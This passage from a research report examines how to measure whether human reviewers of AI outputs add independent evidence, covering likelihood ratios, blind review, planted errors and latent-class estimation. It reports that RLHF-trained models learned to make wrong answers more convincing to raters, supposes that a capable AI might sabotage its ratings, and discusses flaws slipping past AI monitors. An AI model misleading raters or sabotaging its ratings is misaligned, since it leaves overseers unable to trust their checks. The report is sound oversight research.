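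Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show what human raters will add when models far exceed human ability. Both models they compared with human committees had stronger successors by the end of 2026. Shi and colleagues suggest that future systems produce evidence, tests or small subtasks that people can check, even when people could not have found the answer themselves. People would then need to be better than the model at checking one step, which is much easier than being better at the whole task.

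Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. AI systems may still have unexpected weaknesses, and a model trained to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses might not fool a person. A capable AI might also sabotage its ratings. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long experience guarding against that.

Jain and colleagues also argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want. This is true only of people judging their own wishes, since a rater can be wrong about what someone else wants. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, raters had to say which of two replies another person had preferred. On the test items, unassisted committees were right 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, while guessing would give about 50%. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, which may have made the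 choice much harder.

A good enough model might also predict what a group of people would decide. If it always predicted correctly, asking the group would reveal nothing new. But developers would have to keep asking some people to check that its predictions were still correct, especially in new situations or after people had changed their minds.

### Training a model on approval

The experiments so far measured how people judge an existing model. When a developer trains a model on people's judgements, the model can earn more approval by giving more right answers or by making wrong answers more convincing. The second can happen because training selects for outputs that look right to the reviewer.

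Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time, and that raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They therefore approve 72% of its answers. After training, the model is right 72% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive. Raters still approve 90% of the right answers, but they now approve 60% of the wrong ones. Approval has risen by almost ten points, to about 82%, while accuracy has risen by only two. An approval is now weaker evidence that an answer is right, because its likelihood ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.5.

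In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with RLHF to answer reading questions and write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

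Shi and colleagues' later results suggest that AI help could make this problem worse. Of the unsafe plans described in detail in the household-robot dataset, the committees approved about 10% without help, 15% with divided subtasks, and 19% with ranked suggestions. The researchers did not train a model on these judgements, but a developer who did would reward unsafe plans more often if the raters had help.

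## How can a reviewer's independence be measured?

Most organisations already know how often their reviewers agree with the model, because the review software records every approval. This agreement rate is easy to calculate because nobody has to find out which outputs were right. Without that information, however, organisations cannot use the rate to tell whether a reviewer adds evidence.

### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

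Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 right and 100 wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them. Reviewer A approves 810 of the right outputs and 40 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B approves 765 of the right outputs and 85 of the wrong ones. Each reviewer agrees with the model 85% of the time.

Reviewer A approves 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so A's approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and raises the odds that an output is right from 9:1 to about 20:1. Reviewer B approves 85% of both right and wrong outputs, so B's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 9:1.

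Researchers often replace the agreement rate with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa has the same defect, because it estimates chance agreement from how often each party uses each label. Suppose the outputs are yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes", and each reviewer rejects as many "yes" labels as "no" labels. Two parties answering "yes" at random half the time would agree on 50% of items, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.70 for both reviewers.

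Goel and colleagues point out that kappa does not adjust for accuracy. If two parties each answer 90% of such questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items and have a kappa of 0.64. A reviewer who knows nothing and copies 82% of the model's answers could have the same kappa.

### Measures that use the correct answers

An analyst who has ground truth can calculate four better measures. The table shows them for reviewers A and B, assuming each item has two possible answers, so a reviewer who rejects a wrong output has the right answer. As before, e₁ is the model's error rate and e₂ is the reviewer's.

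| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | share of right outputs approved ÷ share of wrong outputs approved | 2.25 | 1 |
| Correction rate | model errors the reviewer gets right ÷ all model errors | 60% | 15% |
| Error correlation (φ) | (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) ÷ √(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂)) | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Gain in prediction | loss using the model alone − loss using both | 0.09 bits | 0 bits |

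The correction rate can mislead without the share of right outputs rejected, because a reviewer can raise it just by rejecting more. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a correction rate of 100%. B corrects 15% of the model's errors but also rejects 15% of its right answers, as someone rejecting at random would.

Shi and colleagues call the share of all items where only the human is right the opportunity, and the share where only the model is right the risk. For B, the opportunity is 1.5% and the risk is 13.5%. Someone who always knew whether B or the model was right could use B to raise accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, even though B's verdicts contain no information. The improvement would come entirely from that person's knowledge, so a positive opportunity does not prove that a reviewer is useful.

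The error correlation comes from rearranging the earlier formula for joint errors. The value at which approval becomes worthless varies between reviewers. It is 0.51 for B, who is wrong on 22% of items, and was 0.56 for the earlier reviewer, who was wrong on 20%. The correlation is most useful for comparing the same reviewer under different conditions.

To estimate how much the reviewer improves prediction, an analyst fits one formula that predicts the truth from the model's answer and another that also uses the reviewer's answer. The analyst then compares their losses on new items, because an extra variable almost always seems to help on the items used for fitting. Both formulas should include the model's confidence if it is available, because a reviewer who doubts only low-confidence outputs may add nothing beyond the model's answer and confidence.

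Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test for whether an expert adds any information at all:

1. Pair cases that look nearly identical in the data available to the model.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the expert's two answers if it lands heads.
3. Repeat the coin tosses to create many shuffled copies of the data.
4. Compare the expert's errors in the real data with those in the copies.

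One test pairs near-identical cases and creates many copies of the data, randomly swapping the expert's answers within pairs in each copy. If the expert used only the information in the data, the swaps should make little difference to the number of errors. If the expert made fewer errors in the real data than in almost all the copies, they probably knew something else that distinguished the paired cases. Analysts can also pair cases by the model's prediction alone to test whether the expert adds anything to that particular model.

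Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors used information the score lacked. A less accurate person can still add information, for example by roughly weighing two clues when the algorithm precisely weighs only one. The test does not measure how much the expert adds. It can also give a false positive when pairs are poorly matched, because the expert may be responding to differences that are also recorded in the model's inputs.

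*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers by measuring whether their actions predict students' later outcomes in ways that administrative data cannot explain. An adviser's action may also change the outcome, so a positive result does not prove that the adviser chose the right students to help.

### A blind answer followed by disclosure

In one design, the reviewer answers before seeing the model's answer, and the software locks that first response. The reviewer then sees the model's answer and gives a final one. In an invented example, the model is right on 900 of 1,000 items with two possible answers each.

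| Illustrative figures | Blind answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right when the model is right | 810 of 900 | 870 of 900 |
| Reviewer right when the model is wrong | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 86% | 89% |
| Error correlation (φ) | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The blind correlation of 0.35 measures shared error, because the reviewer had not seen the model's answer. The increase of 0.39 after the reviewer saw it estimates the effect of exposure. Seeing the model's answer made the reviewer more accurate, but their agreement lost most of its value as evidence. An organisation that kept only the final answers would not know that the reviewer had abandoned at least 30 correct answers.

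The correlation can change just because the reviewer's accuracy changes, so a study should report the correction rate with it. People may also defend an answer they have already given. The gap would then understate the effect of exposure in ordinary review, where reviewers see the model's answer from the start. Adding a comparison group that sees the model's answer immediately would show this.

The blind correlation also does not show why the reviewer and the model share errors. If it falls to zero among items of similar difficulty, they probably share errors because some cases are hard for both. If it remains high, both may rely on the same faulty information.

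Selecting for reviewers' approval can make their errors correlate more with the model's, both before and after they see its output. A model trained for approval may learn to repeat reviewers' mistaken beliefs, so even their blind answers may share its errors. It may also learn to write persuasive explanations, which affect reviewers only once they read them. Detecting the effect of selection therefore requires a comparison with outputs that were not selected for approval, from a model that was not trained for it.

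*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares people's answers before and after they saw an AI's predictions in a task involving faces. It measures how much each set of answers could improve a decision, as a share of the improvement possible with all the available information. People's first answers could provide about 15% of that improvement, and the AI's predictions about 65%. After seeing the predictions, people gave answers that could provide about 30%, less than half the share from the predictions alone.

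### The same item with right or wrong advice

A randomised experiment can separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Researchers take items with known answers and randomly assign each reviewer to see an item with no advice, right advice or wrong advice. Every item is used in all three versions, each seen by different reviewers, so the difficulty of the items cannot explain the results.

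Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time without advice, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. If a model's advice is right 90% of the time, seeing it raises their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average (0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 20). But on two-answer questions, their agreement with the model becomes weaker evidence that the model is right, because the likelihood ratio falls from 2.3 without advice (70 ÷ 30) to 1.7 with it (85 ÷ 50).

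This design detects the effect of seeing the model's advice, but it can hide errors that reviewers and the model share, because the researchers choose which items get wrong advice. If they choose at random, easy items get wrong advice as often as hard ones, whereas a real model errs mostly on hard ones. Researchers can avoid this by showing the model's real mistakes on items it got wrong. Reviewers who see no advice then show how many of those items people would get right on their own.

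The same method can detect selection if researchers randomly vary the source of the output. They could show reviewers wrong answers that a model gave before and after training on human approval, as the earlier experiment with reading questions and programs did. They could also compare randomly chosen drafts with drafts that a program chose because it predicted reviewers would approve them. If reviewers approve a larger share of wrong outputs after training or selection, that process has made errors harder for them to catch.

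Small differences in how researchers handle the groups can invalidate such comparisons. Shi and colleagues initially had about seven unassisted answers per factual question and about three assisted ones. A majority of seven is usually more accurate than a majority of three, so the extra answers made unassisted people look more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of AI help.

On the cultural questions, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers for formatting errors, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE". It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from people working on divided subtasks, whose screens restricted what they could type. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of divided subtasks on those questions. The researchers corrected both problems before publishing.

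### Known errors in the normal queue

Reviewers may work differently when they know they are being tested. An organisation can measure their ordinary performance by slipping cases with known answers into the normal queue. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this at a hospital's breast-screening service.

Over nine months, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. They invented patient names and records, and kept the results out of the official files. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Even with the extra cancers, only about 1% of the scans in the queue showed cancer.

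The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. They wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy scans in the laboratory, compared with 20% in the clinic, though chance could explain that difference.

These figures give a likelihood ratio for a decision to clear a scan. In the laboratory, radiologists cleared 73% of healthy scans and 12% of those with cancer, a ratio of about 6. In the clinic, they cleared 80% and 30%, a ratio of about 2.7. Evans and colleagues think people miss more when targets are rare because they stop searching sooner and are less willing to report ambiguous findings. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, reviewers could do much better on an announced test full of errors than when checking a model that is usually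 right.

Planted errors mainly reveal when reviewers approve work without checking it adequately. To find out whether seeing the model's output is responsible, an organisation also needs to know how many of the same errors reviewers catch without the model's help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring this unaided catch rate periodically, alongside the catch rate in normal work. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors unaided but only 40% in normal work, they have the skill but are not always using it.

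Catching most planted errors does not rule out shared error or selection, because planted errors may differ from the model's own. A person who inserts a wrong date hasn't picked a mistake that both the model and the reviewer find plausible, and training hasn't made that mistake look convincing. Planted errors can also clash with the surrounding text in ways that the model's own errors do not.

Realistic errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers, using a list of 62 types. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them immediately. Making harder ones often meant deleting text, so that a reviewer had to notice that information was missing.

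*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that planted errors can test a reviewer's searching more than its judgement. In its experiment, which did not test people, an AI reviewer checked drafts in which one financial figure might be wrong. The reviewer could look up the original figures one line at a time. It caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Every error was obvious once the reviewer found the right line, which may not be true of a misleading argument or a flawed design.

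An organisation can make planted errors more realistic by reusing the model's past mistakes. However, people have already noticed these mistakes, so they may be easier to catch than those that remain hidden.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report how many planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. This measures the safety of the whole process but not what people add to it. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. The monitors miss 40, and people catch 10 of those. Only 15% of the flaws escape, even though people catch just 25% of the ones the monitors miss. If the monitors never send the other flaws to a person, the result also doesn't show whether people would have recognised them.

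### How many errors a test needs

Only wrong outputs can show how often a reviewer approves wrong outputs. The precision of that rate therefore depends on how many model errors the test includes, however many right outputs the reviewer checks. For a rate p measured on n errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1−p) ÷ n)

If a reviewer approves 40% of the model errors in a sample, that rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way for a sample of 100 errors, and by about 18 points for a sample of 30. Reviewer A's likelihood ratio of 2.25 would have a 95% range of about 1.8 to 2.9 with 100 errors, or 1.5 to 3.5 with 30.

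Researchers comparing two review procedures need nearly 400 model errors for each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 60% to 50%. They need fewer if the same reviewers judge the same errors under both procedures, but then the reviewers may remember the errors.

Such tests take a lot of work when errors are rare. A model that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. At three minutes per output, one reviewer would take 500 hours to check them all, and somebody else would have to establish the correct answers.

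Checking only a sample of the approvals does not save much work. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of this model's right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. The reviewer would reject 1,050 of the 10,000 outputs, including 60 errors, and approve 8,950, including 40 errors. A random sample of 500 approvals would contain only about two errors. Finding the errors a reviewer lets through therefore takes much more checking than finding the ones the reviewer catches.

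Adding reviewers helps only in part, because the errors they judge may be unusually easy or hard. Ten people judging the same 30 errors produce 300 judgements, but still of only 30 errors. In the mammogram study, each radiologist saw only seven or eight planted cases, so the researchers could estimate how the group performed but could not fairly score any individual. Planting errors reduces the number of items a test needs, but planting many would make errors common and might make reviewers more alert.

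### When nobody has the correct answers

Defects found after a review can sometimes show how much the reviewer missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether people found each defect in an AI's work during review, after review or after the work went into use. If reviewers found 60 defects and users later found 20, reviewers appear to have caught 75%. But these records will omit errors that everyone tends to miss. If another 40 defects were never found, reviewers caught only 50%.

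An expert panel can supply reference answers for questions of judgement. Its members should not see the model's answer or the reviewer's, and they should differ from the reviewer in training and sources. A panel that shares the reviewer's mistakes will wrongly credit the reviewer with correcting the model, while one that shares the model's mistakes will count real corrections as errors.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much results can depend on who is on the panel. Afrasyab deleted part of the last message in medical conversations and tested whether AI systems' replies properly handled the missing information. Two independent clinicians judged 50 replies without knowing which system wrote them or how AI judges had scored them. One clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. The four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%.

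The AI judges agreed moderately well with each other (kappa 0.65), but each agreed less with the human consensus (kappa 0.20 to 0.43). As Afrasyab notes, judges who share errors can agree reliably without being right. With 50 items, a figure such as 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Latent-class models try to do without a reference altogether. The correct answer is the latent, or hidden, class, and the method estimates each party's error rates from the pattern of agreements and disagreements. Hui and Walter published the best-known version in 1980 for medical tests. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, which uses it to assess blood tests in animals, lists its requirements:

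- at least two tests, used in at least two populations
- a different rate of disease in each population
- the same error rates for each test in every population
- conditional independence between the tests

The method works by matching the number of unknowns to the number of counts. Two parties who each answer yes or no produce four combinations of answers. Since the total is fixed, three of the four counts are free to vary in each population, so two populations provide six free counts. There are also six unknowns: the rate of disease in each population and two error rates for each party. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent for one population, where three independent tests provide seven free counts for seven unknowns.

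For a model and a reviewer, the last requirement, independence, assumes what we are trying to measure. Suppose a reviewer copies every answer from a model that is wrong 10% of the time. The two never disagree in either population, so a method that assumes independence will estimate that both have an error rate of zero. Allowing for dependence adds at least one more unknown, and six counts are then too few to estimate all the unknowns.

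*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) concludes that latent class estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) shows that the estimated error rates are too low under widely applicable conditions. In data on three hearing tests, latent class analysis estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 12.9% of people with normal hearing, but the figure was 40.1% when measured against a reliable reference test.

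Spencer also describes a survey in which 954 University of Maryland graduates were asked about bad grades in three ways. Among those whose university records showed a D or an F, 26% denied it when asked directly. Latent-class analysis put that rate at 2%. People who forget or hide a bad grade will probably do so each time, and the method treats their consistent answers as accurate.

The closest parallel to human review of AI comes from 411 American burglary and car theft trials in the 1950s, for which researchers had both the judge's and the jury's verdicts. A Hui–Walter analysis estimated that judges found 0% of innocent defendants guilty, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. The judge and jury in each trial had also heard the same evidence, so a lying witness could have misled both.

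Newer latent-class models allow for dependence. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, write that conditional independence is rarely, if ever, considered valid in clinical practice. In their simulations, the model that assumed independence did badly for most kinds of dependence. The most flexible model did best overall, but a more widely used alternative sometimes did worse than the one that assumed independence.

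These models need three or more tests, so an organisation would have to add reviewers or AI systems. It would also have to decide what kinds of dependence to allow. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) notes that researchers cannot always tell whether dependence exists. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found problems with using standard tests of fit to detect dependence in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*.

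Another approach estimates the number of undetected errors from the disagreements between two people. In clinical trials, a second programmer often repeats an analysis without seeing the first programmer's work, and the team investigates any differences. Zheng's *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation* uses the number of differences to estimate how many errors both programmers made.

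Suppose two programmers each carry out an analysis with 1,000 steps, and their results differ on 40. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each was wrong on about 2% of steps, and the estimated number of steps both got wrong is less than one. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the same 40 differences would imply about 15 shared errors. Zheng's method assumes independence, but Zheng also says most undetected errors come from algorithms and data rules based on documents that both programmers use.

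Estimates of the total number of errors based on how many two reviewers both find have the same weakness. If each finds 60 errors and 52 are the same, the standard calculation, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, puts the total at 60 × 60 ÷ 52, or about 69. The reviewers have found 68 different errors between them, so only about one seems to remain. But suppose there are 50 obvious errors, which both always find, and 50 subtle ones, which each independently finds 20% of the time. The expected counts are the same, but 32 errors remain.

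### Review time, override rates and eye movements

Records of how reviewers work can reveal some superficial reviews. If someone approves a 40-page contract in 20 seconds, they did not read it. A long review time is less informative, because the reviewer may have been confused, distracted or looking in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate.

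*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This argument is convincing only if the operator has reviewed enough cases. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that 20 outputs contain no errors, so a reviewer who approves them all may have done nothing wrong. But 500 outputs should contain about ten errors, and a reviewer who approves them all has almost certainly missed several.

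An override rate that matches the model's error rate doesn't prove that the review is good either. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong and a reviewer rejects 100 at random, the rates match, but on average the reviewer rejects 90 correct outputs and only 10 wrong ones.

Eye tracking can show that a radiologist never looked at a tumour. If the radiologist looked at the tumour but didn't report it, eye tracking cannot show whether they failed to recognise it or dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Cursor movements and clicks are weaker evidence, since people can read without moving the mouse and open a document without reading it.

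A record of the reviewer's checks is more informative if one of those checks could have exposed the error. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that revealed the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They ran generic checks that did not reveal the software's hidden defects, and became confident in the work without testing the parts that were wrong.

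## Which review procedures keep judgements independent, and what do they cost?

Hiding a model's answer from reviewers keeps it from influencing their judgement. It doesn't prevent mistakes they would have made anyway, or help them find errors in outputs that a developer has trained the model to make convincing. An organisation should therefore find out why its reviewers miss errors before it pays for a remedy.

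### Answering before seeing the model's answer

An organisation can use blind review in everyday work as well as for measurement by having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this design with two others that also slow people down. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the slower ones, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the design, before they saw the suggestion.

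When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people without AI found the right one 49% of the time. This fell to 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% for people using the slower designs. The slower designs therefore prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by wrong suggestions.

Accuracy across all the meals was almost the same in the slower and ordinary designs (57% and 56%), because people using the slower designs followed fewer right suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. The published averages imply that they followed about 67% of right suggestions and 48% of wrong ones, compared with about 72% and 64% in the ordinary designs. Their agreement was therefore better evidence that a suggestion was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 compared with 1.1 in the ordinary designs. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would see almost no benefit from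 the slower designs.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three slower designs, so their experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the slower designs more complex. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from them.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested blind review on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

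The researchers looked separately at findings on which experts usually agree, where the reference answers were most reliable. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with 96% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. Those who gave their own answers first agreed with 94% and 34%. The likelihood ratio of agreement was about 2.5 in the first group and 2.8 in the second. The study was so small that chance could easily explain this difference.

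Answering before seeing the AI's answers took no extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Seeing the AI's answers first may have saved little work because everyone had to consider the same 33 findings. Blind review would add far more time in a task like the one in the bowel-disease study, where starting from the model's answers cut the time by more than half.

When the veterinary radiologists saw that the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer only 5% of the time, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. By contrast, the radiologists in the Milan mammogram experiment often abandoned a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one.

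Recording a reviewer's first answer preserves evidence that the final answer can lose. In the colorectal study analysed by Campagner and colleagues, endoscopists were right 77% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 80% afterwards. But based on the published counts, their agreement with the AI was stronger evidence that the AI was right before they saw its answer (a likelihood ratio of 1.8) than afterwards (1.6). A hospital could use the final answer to treat the patient and the first one to judge how much support the AI's answer has.

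Blind review is harder when the output is a long report or a program, because the reviewer cannot write a whole version first. The reviewer could instead write down what a good answer must contain, or which tests a program must pass, before opening the model's output. This takes less time, but it keeps the reviewer's judgement independent only on the points they thought of beforehand.

### Staged disclosure in forensic laboratories

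Forensic examiners cannot stay blind to everything, because they eventually have to compare the crime-scene evidence with a suspect's. Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which they see things. In this method, proposed in the letter *Context Management Toolbox*, examiners analyse the crime-scene trace and state how confident they are in their conclusions before they see reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint. The procedure then limits how far they may change their earlier analysis.

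A later version extends the method to other kinds of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Itiel Dror writes in *Biased and Biasing* that the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order partly because of the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

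*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment that illustrates the problem staging addresses. Participants compared an unknown culprit's face with those of three candidates, and were shown random similarity scores that they were told came from the software. They thought candidates with higher scores looked more like the culprit. None of the candidates was the culprit, but 74% of participants picked one. The experiment shows that a score can change how similar two faces look to people, but it doesn't show how many of these errors staging would prevent.

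A reviewer of AI output could follow the same order by reading a contract, noting its risky clauses, and only then opening the model's summary, followed by its confidence score. Somebody else, or the software, has to control access to the material, which is difficult for an expert who works alone. Strict limits on later changes could also stop a reviewer from correcting an oversight, so it may be better to allow changes but require the reviewer to record a reason.

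### Separate answers and a third person

An organisation can also hide the model's answer from the reviewer throughout and have a third person settle any disagreement. Some census offices and breast-screening programmes have used this procedure with two people instead of a person and a model.

Most of the extra work comes from having the reviewer answer every item in full and a third person settle the disagreements. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and a reviewer on 20%, with unrelated errors. In 1,000 items, they disagree on 260, and the model is wrong on 80 of those. The third person must therefore examine 260 items to correct 80 errors. Another 20 errors pass unnoticed because the model and the reviewer give the same wrong answer.

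The arbitrator who settles disputes between the model and the reviewer should also judge independently. In the Stockholm trial, the radiologists who discussed flagged scans seemed to trust the AI's flags less than their colleagues' flags. To prevent this, the arbitrator could examine the case first and then see the two answers unlabelled and in random order. Including a few cases on which the model and reviewer agreed would help reveal the errors they share.

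### Reviewers with different information or methods

If the model and the reviewer make the same mistakes even when they work separately, the organisation needs a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't or checks in a different way. The reviewer might telephone the customer, inspect the machine, consult a source the model did not have, or test a program on new data. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinical history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked. Hiring a second person with the same training and documents may add much less, as the similar faults in Knight and Leveson's separately written programs suggest.

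A less accurate reviewer can be the better choice if their mistakes differ from the model's. The table compares two reviewers of a model that is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions.

| Illustrative figures | Similar to the model (φ = 0.4) | Different from the model (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own error rate | 20% | 30% |
| Share of model errors the reviewer gets right | 32% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 1.25 | 2.3 |
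| Disagreements per 1,000 items | 164 | 340 |

The less accurate reviewer catches more than twice as many of the model's errors, but also creates about twice as many disputes. Much of the benefit is lost if nobody has time to settle those disputes. Collecting different information can also be slow, especially if the reviewer has to interview someone or repeat a measurement.

A different AI model is a cheaper second checker, but not necessarily an independent one. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse hundreds of studies, then had an agent from another model family check samples of the work. The two models' results agreed closely, but the researchers warn that this does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors. The researchers also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage.

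### Reviewers who took no part in training

If a developer trains a model on reviewers' approval, the same reviewers cannot fairly judge whether training made the model better or only more persuasive. The developer can reserve separate reviewers and tests before training starts. The results from these reviewers and tests must not influence training or the choice of drafts.

This helps only if the new reviewers are not fooled by the same things. In the earlier example, a program searches ten drafts for one that a particular reviewer will approve, and the likelihood ratio of that reviewer's approval falls from 3 to about 1.03. Suppose an outside reviewer is just as careful, but approves 60% of the wrong drafts that the first reviewer would approve and 92% of the right ones. The outsider's approval of the selected drafts then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which makes it much better evidence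 than the first reviewer's approval, though their shared tastes still weaken it.

The experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing to people shows why reserving reviewers matters, but it did not test whether doing so solves the problem. The developer must also pay for judgements that it cannot use to improve the model. If it keeps retraining the model until the reserved reviewers approve, it is selecting for their approval too, and it will need new reviewers and tests.

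### The case for showing people the answer

Under all these procedures, reviewers lose the reminders and shortcuts that a model's answer can provide. People can also make a good model's decisions worse by overruling it.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured the gains and losses in the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance, in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

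People and AI together did better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

In one set of experiments in the review, people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. In the same set, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 55% accurate alone and 69% with an AI that was also 73% accurate, so they did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

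This explanation fits the three clinical studies in which Campagner and colleagues found that the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In all three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI before they saw its answer. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI.

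*AutoAnalysis*, which the same three researchers released in October 2026, updates the earlier findings for generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone, so the second result rests on much less evidence. The analysis also excluded work that had not passed peer review, and the experiments it covered differed so much that the averages cannot predict the result of a particular review procedure.

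The experiments may also understate what people could do with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need to learn how to adapt their use of an AI and calls for experiments that test this learning.

Both reviews measured how well people performed with AI, not how much their approval adds as evidence. But for an organisation that only wants the most accurate decision, these results are a strong reason not to let a reviewer make the final decision when the model is more accurate.

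Some kinds of help, such as the selected evidence shown without a verdict in the fact-checking experiment, avoid much of the harm. When the source can settle the question, showing the reviewer the model's answer with a link to the relevant passage may be more useful than hiding the answer.

### Assigning cases instead of assisting

An organisation can also let the model decide some cases and a person decide the others. Each case gets only one opinion, so nobody can mistake a reviewer's approval of the model's answer for independent evidence. This saves time but removes the chance that a second opinion will expose an error.

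It is hard to know in advance whether the model or a person will do better on a case. Suppose an office has 800 routine cases and 200 unusual ones. The model is right on 98% of the routine cases and 70% of the unusual ones, while a person is right on 92% and 85%. The model alone would get 924 cases right and the person alone 906. Giving the model all the routine cases and the person all the unusual ones would raise the total to 954.

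If the sorting rule sent the person only half the unusual cases and 100 routine ones, the total would be 933. If it sent 200 cases at random, the total would be about 920, which is worse than using the model for everything. The weak confidence measures in Shi and colleagues' tests suggest that a good sorting rule can be hard to find.

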